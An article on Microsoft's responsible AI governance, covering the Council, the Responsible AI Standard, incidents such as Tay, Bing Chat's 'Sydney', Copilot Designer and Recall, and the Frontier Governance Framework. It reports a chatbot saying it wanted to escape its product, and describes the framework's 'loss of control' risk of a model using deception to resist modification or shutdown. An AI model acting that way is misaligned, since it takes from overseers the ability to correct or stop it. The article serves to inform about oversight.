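# Microsoft's Responsible AI Council and the company's responsible AI governance

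## The Council, the Office and the Standard, 2016 to 2022

Microsoft's Responsible AI Council is a forum of senior executives that oversees how the company applies its internal rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead it. A central team, the Office of Responsible AI, writes the rules and reviews the uses of AI that could do people the most harm. The rules make up the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft's teams must follow when they build an AI system.

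Microsoft built this structure when few laws dealt specifically with AI, and Microsoft (2022) gave that gap as a reason for writing its own rules. It is harder to establish how far the rules govern what the company releases, since most public information about how they work internally comes from Microsoft.

### From Tay to the first Standard

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans between 18 and 24. Within a day a group of users got it to post abuse. Ingram (2016) reported that the bot denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised. It had added filters and run user studies and stress tests before the release, but it wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience. The company had prepared for many kinds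 of abuse but missed this one, a failure it called a "critical oversight".

Microsoft traces its responsible AI work to a different event of the same year, an essay by its chief executive, Satya Nadella (Smith, 2023, *Governing AI*). Nadella argued that the debate about AI should concern the values of the people and institutions that create it.

The first body to follow was the Aether Committee, an internal advisory group of researchers, engineers and policy experts. Smith founded it with Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft Research, who became its chair. Accounts differ on the year. The page *Aether Committee* on Horvitz's website gives 2016, as does Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* (2020). A later Microsoft timeline gives 2017, as does MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*. Horvitz's page also calls 2017 the committee's first year, so most likely the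 founders agreed on the committee in 2016 and it began work in 2017. By 2019 it had grown to more than 100 employees, according to Axios's *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics*.

Aether could only advise, but its advice sometimes led Microsoft to turn down business. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed criteria for identifying "sensitive" uses of AI, which would then go through a special review before deployment. The working group took hard cases to the full committee, and the committee took open questions to Microsoft's senior leadership, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. In a 2018 talk reported by CIO Dive, Horvitz said Microsoft had ended sales to potential customers on human rights grounds. Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. Microsoft (2021) dates this refusal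 to 2018 and says the review found the use premature, partly because the technology would have had to work in uncontrolled surroundings and partly because laws on facial recognition did not yet exist.

In 2018 Microsoft also adopted six AI principles, which Aether had helped to draft: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Each is a short statement of aim, too general for an engineer to build much from. Fairness, for example, means that AI systems should treat all people equitably, and accountability means that people should answer for the systems and stay in control of them. CMSWire counted more than 30 similar sets of principles in the technology industry and found many of them too abstract to give customers practical guidance.

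In 2019, Microsoft set up the Office of Responsible AI inside its legal and corporate affairs organisation to turn the principles into rules. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, leads it as chief responsible AI officer. The Office sets company-wide rules, prepares staff and customers to apply them, and works on public policy. It also took over the review of sensitive uses from Aether, which went back to advising on new and unsettled questions.

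The Office wrote the first Responsible AI Standard with colleagues across the company and issued it internally in autumn 2019. Ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams tried it. According to Microsoft, the teams liked the examples of how problems can arise but struggled with the open-ended wording. Their requests for concrete requirements and criteria shaped the second version.

### What the Council does

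Microsoft's descriptions of the Council give no founding date. In January 2021 the company named Aether, the Office and an engineering group called RAISE as the centre of its responsible AI governance, without mentioning a Council. By 2023, in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, Crampton described the Council as an established body and said Nadella had supported its creation. The Council was probably created between those two accounts, although its absence from a blog post is weak evidence that it did not yet exist.

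According to Crampton, the Council met "regularly" and included representatives of the research, policy and engineering teams dedicated to responsible AI, among them people from Aether and the Office. Senior business leaders who were accountable for putting the rules into practice also sat on it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) instead describes a membership of corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including engineering and sales, and quarterly oversight meetings.

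The difference may be only in the wording. If it reflects a real change, Microsoft has moved the Council away from its specialists and towards the executives whose divisions build and sell the products. Those executives can more easily make a division comply, but they also have more to lose from a delay. The Council seems to supervise the programme as a whole, since four meetings a year leave little time for individual products when the Office handles several hundred sensitive cases annually.

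The Council's stated tasks fit that reading. Smith called it a forum for "leadership alignment and accountability" in carrying out the responsible AI programme. In an undated article about AI projects inside its IT division, Microsoft lists strategic guidance and executive sponsorship among the Council's contributions. None of these tasks amounts to approving or stopping a product. On an undated training page, Microsoft assigns the final decision on the most sensitive and novel matters to the Senior Leadership Team, the group of top executives around Nadella, and does not mention the Council.

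None of these descriptions credits the Council with a particular decision. The closest is a general statement in the IT article that the Council's expertise helps teams avoid delayed releases and rollbacks. That statement may refer to a different body, because Microsoft's *Guiding hands* lists a "Responsible AI Council" among three councils that steer the IT division's AI projects. When Microsoft reports a specific refusal or restriction, it credits the review of sensitive uses or the Standard.

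In the product teams, responsible AI champions advise their colleagues on the rules and pass on cases that need review, usually on top of a full-time job. Microsoft describes their role as informing decision-makers "instead of policing". In each division, a responsible AI lead supports the corporate vice president who connects the division to the Council. The Office coordinates this network and runs the reviews. Above the Council, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board of directors oversees the programme and meets its leaders regularly.

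It is less clear whom the Office itself reports to. Crampton wrote in 2023 that she reports to Smith, while the article on the IT division describes the Office as reporting "into the Microsoft Board of Directors". Both can be true if Smith manages Crampton and the Office also regularly updates the board committee on its work. In a dispute over a release, an office that answered only to the board could object without going through the executives, whereas Crampton's manager is the company's president and one of the Council's two leaders.

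Crampton also wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI at Microsoft in 2023, 129 of them full time. In the same post she confirmed that the company had closed its Ethics & Society team. Microsoft had first moved some of the team's members into user research and design groups, and the closure affected the remaining seven. Crampton defended the closure as a way of spreading expertise through the company, in line with the champions model.

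### Version 2 of the Standard

Microsoft published version 2 of the Standard on 21 June 2022, and it remained the basis of the company's rules until the 2026 revision. A core group of more than 30 scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote it, according to a Microsoft reference guide. It sets 17 goals under the six principles. Each goal has requirements, which are the steps a team has to take, and many requirements come with recommended tools.

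| Principle | Goals |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Impact assessment; oversight of significant adverse impacts; fitness for purpose; data governance; human oversight and control |
| Transparency | Systems that people can understand when they make decisions with them; information on capabilities and limits; disclosure that a person is dealing with AI |
| Fairness | Similar quality of service for different demographic groups; small disparities in the allocation of things like jobs, credit and housing; fewer outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups |
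| Reliability and safety | Evaluation of the conditions for safe use; quick repair of failures; monitoring after release |
| Privacy and security | Compliance with the company's privacy standard; compliance with its security policy |
| Inclusiveness | Compliance with the company's accessibility standards |

Nine of the 17 goals apply to every AI system. Whether the transparency and fairness goals apply mostly depends on what a system does. The three goals in the last two rows refer teams to rules Microsoft already had.

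Some of the Standard's goals grew out of failures. In March 2020 an academic study showed that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. In Crampton's post on the launch of version 2, Microsoft (2022) conceded that its testing before release had not covered the real diversity of speech. The company brought in a sociolinguist, sought to collect more varied data, and then wrote the procedure into the Standard's fairness goals. As with Tay, Microsoft had learned of the problem from outsiders after release. Version 2 was supposed to help the company find such problems at the design stage.

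The main instrument for doing so is the impact assessment, a form that a team completes before development starts. The template from Microsoft (2022) has five sections:

1. The team describes the system in plain language: its purpose, features, languages, regions and planned release dates. It also lists the intended uses, meaning who will use the system, for what task and in what setting.
2. For each intended use, the team explains why the system is a valid solution to the problem and lists everyone it affects, with possible benefits and harms. It then rates the maturity of the technology, the difficulty of the task, the role left to humans and the complexity of the surroundings.
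3. The team records legal or internal restrictions, known limitations, uses to avoid, and the consequences of failure and of misuse. The check for Sensitive Uses belongs here.
4. The team sets out what data the system needs and whether existing data sets are suitable.
5. The team gathers the harms in one table with first ideas for reducing them, marks which of the 17 goals apply, and obtains the reviewers' signatures.

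Teams must update the form at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. The sign-off is fairly light. A reviewer confirms that the document benefited from collaboration and from different kinds of expertise within the team. Each part of the company decides which further approvals a team needs before development can begin.

A Sensitive Use review adds a second layer. A team must report its system to the Office if the use or misuse of the system could meet any one of three triggers:

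- It could affect a person's legal status or rights, or their access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare, including the terms on which they get it.
- It could cause a person significant physical or psychological injury.
- It could restrict, infringe upon or undermine a person's ability to realise their human rights.

The wording is broad and covers misuse, so it includes products with a harmless purpose that others could use to cause harm. When a report arrives, the Office's Sensitive Uses team reviews the impact assessment and product documents with the project team and its champion, and consults specialists where needed. Particularly novel or high-impact cases go to a panel of Microsoft experts in fields such as engineering, human rights and law. The Sensitive Uses team then issues requirements for that project, in addition to those in the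 Standard. Smith wrote that Microsoft had declined some projects after such reviews.

For many goals in version 2 of the Standard, the team defines "Responsible Release Criteria", thresholds the system should meet, and measures the system against them. Under the first fairness goal, for instance, the team documents any minimum level of performance it wants for all groups and the largest difference it will accept between them. The Standard supplies no numbers. A missed threshold does not automatically block a release. If a system misses its criteria for human oversight, for example, the team and its reviewers agree on a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed", and in a Sensitive Use the Office also takes part.

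The rule on fitness for purpose is stricter. If evidence shows that a system does not do what Microsoft offers it for, the team must either remove that use from its customer materials and warn current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. The Office decides how to proceed in one situation, when a Sensitive Use requires higher quality than normal and the system fails to reach it. The text gives the Council no role.

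### Azure Face

The best-documented application of version 2 was to Azure Face, a service already on sale in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Customers' software can use it to find, compare and analyse faces in images. Uber, for example, used Microsoft's technology to check that the driver matched the account on file (Fortune, 2022). The service also offered to infer a person's emotional state, age and gender from a photograph.

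On the day it published version 2, Microsoft announced that it would retire those inferences. Crampton presented the decision as part of aligning Azure Face with the Standard and linked it to the fitness-for-purpose goal. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, and that expressions do not reliably indicate feelings across regions, demographic groups and situations. If so, better engineering would not make the feature valid. The experts also raised privacy concerns. Microsoft added in its Azure blog announcement that customers could misuse such predictions to stereotype people or deny them services.

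Microsoft treated the service's other functions differently according to risk. The dates come from the announcement and Microsoft's service notice, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022).

| Function of Azure Face | New customers | Existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Inference of emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup | No access from 21 June 2022 | Access until 30 June 2023, then retirement |
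| Identifying a person, or verifying that two faces match | Application and approval necessary from 21 June 2022 | Approval necessary to keep access after 30 June 2023 |
| Detecting a face and features such as blur, glasses or head pose | Open to all | Open to all |

The approval scheme in the middle row, which Microsoft calls Limited Access, also covered celebrity recognition in two other Azure services. The scheme came out of earlier Sensitive Use reviews, including one of Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a real person's voice closely enough to deceive listeners. Customers must apply for access and disclose their intended use, which must be one that Microsoft has already defined as acceptable.

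So Microsoft could use the Standard to take a feature away from paying customers, which is more than many corporate ethics codes have achieved. It is less certain that the Standard caused the decision. *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* (Hill, 2022) noted that activists and academics had been calling such software biased, unreliable and invasive for years, and had argued that companies should not sell it. Microsoft was acknowledging some of that criticism. Version 2 gave the company a rule for acting on it, and existing customers still had a year to adapt.

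The retirement was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The Emotional AI Lab observed in its *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that the retirement applied only to Azure Face and to "open-ended" access through a programming interface. For every other system that claims to read emotions, Microsoft promised careful analysis, which the lab considered a much weaker commitment. The objection is fair, given Microsoft's own wording. Microsoft also kept the retired capabilities for its own accessibility products, such as the Seeing AI app, saying that they can be valuable to people with disabilities in a controlled setting.

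## Bing Chat, the OpenAI safety board, Copilot Designer and Recall, 2022 to 2025

In the months after publishing version 2 of the Standard, Microsoft prepared to put models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, into its search engine and other mass-market products. The new rules were hard to apply to these products because teams must list a system's intended uses in an impact assessment, but people can ask a general chatbot almost anything.

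### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

OpenAI built the models and Microsoft built products on them, so the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models. In a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit of 2023, Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, "well ahead of regulation". The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product.

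For each review, staff prepared documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, drawing on Microsoft's Standard and OpenAI's experience. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the product, where it could add filters and other safeguards and measure their effect. In describing the board, Microsoft does not name the members or explain what would happen if the two companies disagreed.

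The paper gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that went through this process. But in 2022 Microsoft had already tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. The users did not know which model they were using, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

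Microsoft's account of the test changed. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well be accurate for 2020, but it left out the model used in 2022. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the unapproved test to The New York Times. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, denied that the India tests had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Microsoft should have been able to tell from its own records which model it had shown to the public, so the mistaken denial reflects badly on its record-keeping or internal communication.

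Members of OpenAI's board say that they, too, learned of the test late. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled in the same passage, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, that the missed review "was kind of completely ignored".

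A book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey adds a second complaint about the safety board. According to a summary of an excerpt, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later found that it had approved only one.

McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left the board after he returned, so they have reason to stress his failings. Their complaints are mainly about his honesty and only indirectly about Microsoft. But Microsoft's own confirmation supports the central fact.

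The dispute came up in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that the jury watched a recorded deposition in which McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra's report does not link this allegation to the joint board.

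It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft described it as active in 2023 and expected its process to "evolve over time". Neither company appears to have announced the board's end.

### Bing Chat and "Sydney"

Microsoft opened its new chatbot, Bing Chat, to a limited group of users in February 2023. According to the company, it had already worked with OpenAI to red-team the underlying model, meaning that testers deliberately attacked it to find its failures. A team of experts from several disciplines had then red-teamed the chatbot itself in numerous rounds. It said other testers had used the chatbot as ordinary users would, to find out what could go wrong.

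Microsoft also developed new ways to measure harmful content, answers that the sources did not support, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Smith wrote at the time that much of this work "was without precedent".

Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or strange. The best known was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot told Roose its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. It also claimed that he was "not happily married".

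Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, because the problems tended to start in long ones. In its paper for the UK summit, the company lists such limits among its measures for managing risk and says they reduce "conversational drift". They appear alongside safeguards such as content filters and the gradual release, so a reader could easily assume the five-turn limit was part of the original design, although Microsoft added it after the problems appeared.

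Microsoft had received warnings about the chatbot during the tests in India. According to a post that Semafor found on a Microsoft forum, the chatbot told a user that she was "irrelevant and doomed". The customer service representative who answered her complaint did not seem to know which product it concerned. Another user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated the tests and the complaints to November 2022, about three months before the launch.

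Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

The model behind those Indian replies may not have been the one Microsoft launched in February, so the complaints do not prove that the company had seen the same fault. But they described very similar behaviour publicly on Microsoft's own site. Microsoft can fairly argue that a limited preview is meant to expose such problems while the audience is small, and it acted quickly once the press reported them. However, the India test was also a limited release, and its feedback never reached the people who needed it.

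### The end of the Ethics & Society team

On 6 March 2023, a few weeks after the Sydney conversations, Microsoft told the remaining members of its Ethics & Society team that it was eliminating the team. The Office of Responsible AI wrote rules, and the team helped designers apply them to particular products. One former employee told the newsletter Platformer that people would read the Office's principles and say they did not know how the principles applied, and that the team's job was to show them.

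Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* traced the closure to the hurry to release OpenAI's technology. The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. In a recording Platformer obtained of a meeting after that reorganisation, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Scott and Nadella were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". He said much of the team would move elsewhere because of that pressure. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined because "the pressures remain the same".

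Crampton replied with a different account of the closure in the May 2023 post where she counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI. She wrote that Microsoft had moved specialists into other teams and had also made "critical new investments" in the team responsible for selling access to OpenAI's models through Azure.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Crampton's figure of seven people is correct for the last step but leaves out how large the team had been, and Platformer's headline gives little idea of how many people still worked on responsible AI elsewhere. Crampton's explanation is harder to reconcile with the recording, in which Montgomery told the affected staff that the reason was speed. Montgomery also named Scott, who led the Council that oversaw responsible AI, as one of the two executives pushing for fast releases.

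Before it closed, the team had examined Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written prompts. In a 2022 memo, its researchers warned that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". They proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work, but the product's managers decided how much of this advice to take. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few test countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

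### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Microsoft later renamed the image tool Copilot Designer and moved it to a newer model, DALL-E 3. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested it and found that it could add violent or sexual content to harmless requests. Jones's main example in O'Brien (2024), *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, is the prompt "car accident", for which the tool sometimes returned a picture of a sexually objectified woman.

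Other results included teenagers with assault rifles, underage drinking and drug use, and demons and monsters alongside terms from the abortion debate. CNBC, which first reported the case, reproduced such images. GZERO Media also listed Disney-branded handguns and vape pens, and the film character Elsa in the wreckage of Gaza.

Jones spent three months trying to get Microsoft to act. By his account, the company first advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did. In December 2023 he published a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. A manager then told him that Microsoft's legal team demanded that he delete it, and he "reluctantly" did. He later contacted the attorney general of Washington state and staff of the US Senate.

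On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board of directors. He wanted the company to withdraw the tool until it was safer. According to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he also asked for an adult rating for the Android app, then rated "E for Everyone", and an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of responsible AI incidents.

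The last request concerned the governance system directly. Jones wrote that Microsoft had told him to email the Office of Responsible AI. According to the summary of his letter in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, the Office apparently did not track the complaints it received that way. Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". Shaw added that the Office had met to review his reports, according to a copy of a Verge article on the website TechYes. Both sides may be right, since the Office could have discussed one persistent employee's reports without having a system for tracking everyone else's.

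Jones said the "core issue" was in OpenAI's model, but also that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. If so, the weak point was the safeguards Microsoft had added to its own product, which its separate product review was supposed to check.

Two days after the letters, Microsoft had changed the filters. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that the tool now blocked prompts such as "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. It would not generate images of children or teenagers as assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could be suspended for repeated violations. It could still produce violent car crash scenes and apparent copyright violations. Blocking phrases that had appeared in the press removed the most embarrassing examples but did little to address Jones's broader complaint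 that the tool added harmful content nobody had asked for.

More than two years later, in its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft wrote that it had updated its whistleblower policy and process over the past year, "including to address AI concerns". It said the aim was to give employees confidence in reporting problems, and did not mention Jones. It also reported formalising 13 playbooks for responding to AI incidents in 2025. Both steps relate to the weakness Jones described, although a policy update does not show how Microsoft would treat the next employee who went public.

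### Windows Recall

On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that captures images of the user's screen every few seconds so the user can search them later. Microsoft planned to ship it on a new line of computers from 18 June, switched on by default. The company stressed that the images would stay on the user's machine.

Security researchers who tried early versions found that this protected users less than it seemed to. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, showed that Recall extracted text from the images and kept it in a database readable as plain text while the user was logged in. Malicious software on the computer could therefore copy a searchable record of nearly everything the person had seen or typed. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a program that collected the data automatically.

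On 7 June Microsoft announced that users would have to turn on Recall themselves and confirm their identity with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN before viewing the record. A week later it dropped the feature from the June launch. In September it presented a redesign that encrypted the images, processed them in an isolated part of the system, tried to filter out passwords and card numbers, and let users remove Recall completely. Volunteer testers received it in November, and the general release began in April 2025, eleven months after Microsoft first announced Recall.

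Some evidence suggests that the responsible AI process covered Recall. In the September post on the redesign, David Weston, a Microsoft vice president for security, wrote that the company had completed a responsible AI impact assessment under its six principles. He also listed months of internal attack testing and a review by an outside security firm. The post does not show that the assessment came before the May announcement, and it does not mention a Sensitive Use review, the extra check for high-impact systems.

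Even an early assessment might have missed the database, because version 2 of the Standard handled security mostly by referring teams to Microsoft's existing security policy. A team could complete the form while relying on another process to find this kind of flaw.

### Before or after release

People outside Microsoft exposed the main problems with Recall and Bing Chat, Recall's before the feature shipped and Bing Chat's while only a limited group of users had access. In every case except Recall, Microsoft had also received a warning that did not stop or delay the product. OpenAI advised against the India test, early testers in India complained about the chatbot, and Jones, a Microsoft employee, reported the images for months. Microsoft's reviews may have caught many other faults that never became public, so these cases cannot show how often its process works.

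These episodes show how quickly Microsoft could act under public pressure. It limited Bing Chat's conversations within days of the Sydney reports, changed Copilot Designer's filters within two days of Jones's letters, and made Recall optional less than three weeks after announcing it. Those first fixes were evidently not difficult, and Microsoft could have made the ones to Bing Chat and Copilot Designer sooner if it had taken the earlier warnings as seriously as the headlines.

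## Frontier models and agents, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft built Bing Chat and Copilot Designer on OpenAI's models. For years, its agreement with OpenAI barred it from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) and capped the size of the models it could train, Fortune (2025) reported. The companies renegotiated the deal in 2025. That November, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the Microsoft AI division (MAI), announced a team to build frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time.

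In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman describes the aim, "humanist superintelligence", as very capable systems that work on particular problems within set limits and leave people in control. He told Business Insider that Microsoft "needs to be self-sufficient in AI", a remark that also appears in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the push as an attempt to catch up in an expensive race.

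The joint Deployment Safety Board was responsible for approving releases of OpenAI's models, but Microsoft has to judge the dangers of its own frontier models itself.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about their most capable models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* grew out of them. The company first issued it in February 2025 and revised it a year later, after the European Union, California and New York had settled rules of their own for such models. Microsoft now looks for five capabilities:

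- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model gives significant help to someone trying to develop and use one.
- **Offensive cyberoperations:** the model gives significant help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks.
- **Advanced autonomy:** the model completes expert-level tasks on its own, including AI research.
- **Loss of control:** the model undermines human control, for example by deception, until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.
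- **Harmful manipulation:** the model strategically distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Microsoft added the last two in the 2026 revision.

Microsoft first screens models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The benchmarks cover six general abilities that Microsoft treats as precursors to the five capabilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft picks benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, so it has to keep replacing them as models improve. A test that every model passes cannot be used to detect an advance.

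The screening applies to any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or New York's RAISE Act. Microsoft runs it during and after the main phase of training, after further training, and before release. It repeats the screening at least every six months because new tools and extra training can make an existing model more capable.

Microsoft does not publish the score at which a model receives closer examination. It acknowledges that the method is indirect and intends to test directly for dangerous capabilities as evaluations mature. Until then, the method might miss a model that has ordinary general abilities but is unusually capable in a field such as virology.

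A model that shows frontier capabilities in the screening goes on to a deeper assessment. Testers attack it and check whether it has any of the tracked capabilities at a high or critical level. They must also try to bring out its full abilities by training it further on the dangerous task, connecting it to useful tools or running several copies together. The effort should match the resources a real attacker could have. Outside experts take part if Microsoft employees who are independent of the team that built the model decide that the risk warrants it.

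Microsoft may also weigh factors outside the model, such as safeguards in the product and how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. There is a good argument for this comparison, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But it means that the same model can look less risky each time a competitor releases a stronger one.

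The deeper assessment ends with a score of low, medium, high or critical for each capability. Microsoft describes what the scores mean for three of the five.

| Level | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No answer, or only public information | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack | A few basic tasks, including software tasks of less than an hour |
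| Medium | Some help for a PhD-level expert with a known threat | Partly automates simple phishing or spoofing for a low-skilled attacker | Tasks of a few hours, with human help when complex errors occur |
| High | Meaningful help for an expert with a novel threat, or for someone with a science or engineering education with a known one | Meaningful help for a low-to-medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive attacks | Several days' worth of general work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
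| Critical | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or far lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert with ample resources defeat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

A good deal depends on what counts as "meaningful" help. Microsoft defends such qualitative thresholds as flexible enough for a young science.

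Microsoft may release a model that scores low or medium under its ordinary rules. If a model scores high or critical, Microsoft adds safeguards, tests it again, and may release it only once the score falls to low or medium. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can. This is stricter than version 2 of the Standard, under which a missed threshold did not automatically block a release.

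The safeguards Microsoft lists are training the model to refuse harmful requests, giving customers guidance, monitoring for abuse, and releasing the model to trusted users first. These suit weapons and hacking better than autonomy, because a model that refuses to help with a nerve agent can stay useful for nearly everything else. But a model can reach the high level for autonomy by handling most coding tasks as well as an expert, which customers would want. Microsoft does not explain how it would bring such a model back to medium without making it worse at coding.

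Microsoft also gives more dangerous models stronger protection against theft. Models rated high-risk get encryption and tight limits on who can access their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. For critical models, Microsoft acknowledges that security practices need more work before they can be effective.

### The executives who decide

The "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program", or their delegates, make the final decision on a model's release after receiving results and a recommendation from the people who tested it. In the recommendation, the testers must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The officers or delegates also judge whether the testers made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do.

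The description would fit Smith and Scott, who lead the Council, but Microsoft does not name the officers in the framework, so it is only a plausible guess that the two of them decide on frontier releases.

Microsoft requires staff who decide whether to bring in outside experts to be independent of the development team, but it sets no such condition for a delegate who approves a release. The written rules would therefore allow an executive of the division that built a model to approve its release. Internal audit and the board of directors oversee the whole process, which offers some protection against that.

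### Other companies' models

Microsoft also sells and modifies models that others have built. Under the framework, the company screens a modified model if Microsoft's fine-tuning, or further training, took more than one third of the computing power that went into the base model.

If the developer used 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train the base model, Microsoft would have to screen its modified version once Microsoft's own training passed 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers often keep their figure secret. Microsoft then assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

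This default is stricter than the ordinary rule for very large models and more lenient for smaller ones. If the secret figure were really 10²⁶, Microsoft would have to screen its version after adding little more than 3% of the original computation, whereas the ordinary rule would allow 33%. If the figure were 5 × 10²⁴, the ordinary threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴, and Microsoft could do twice that much training before the screening applied.

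Ordinary customisation needs far less computing power than either threshold. When Microsoft offers a largely unchanged model from OpenAI or from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, it does almost no fine-tuning, so this rule does not apply. The rest of Microsoft's programme still applies, including the Standard and, if a product meets one of the triggers, a Sensitive Use review. But those rules mostly concern the product and its uses. To assess whether the model itself could help someone build a weapon, Microsoft depends largely on the developer's tests or, for OpenAI's models, on the joint safety board, if it still exists.

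Dividing the work this way is defensible, because the developer knows its model best and a second full assessment by every company that resells it would waste effort. Oddly, though, Microsoft could offer its customers another company's model at a level of autonomy that would stop Microsoft from releasing a model of its own.

### Risks without thresholds

The framework has no table of risk levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to evaluate models for both before release and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria". Without levels, nobody can check whether a model's risk has fallen to medium, so the release rule is hard to apply to these two capabilities.

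In its transparency report, Microsoft lists the change among its achievements of the past year, saying it updated the framework "to address loss of control risks". It also says in the report that the changes of early 2026 "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". The second statement is more informative, because the revision commits Microsoft to watch for models that escape control but does not yet establish when such a risk would be too high.

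### The 2026 Standard

The Responsible AI Standard had also fallen behind the products. Microsoft had added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and in 2024 and 2025 it issued separate guidance on topics such as agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions to carry out multi-step tasks. In the year to mid-2026 it rebuilt the Standard, drawing on more than 80 employees from over 30 teams and an analysis of more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

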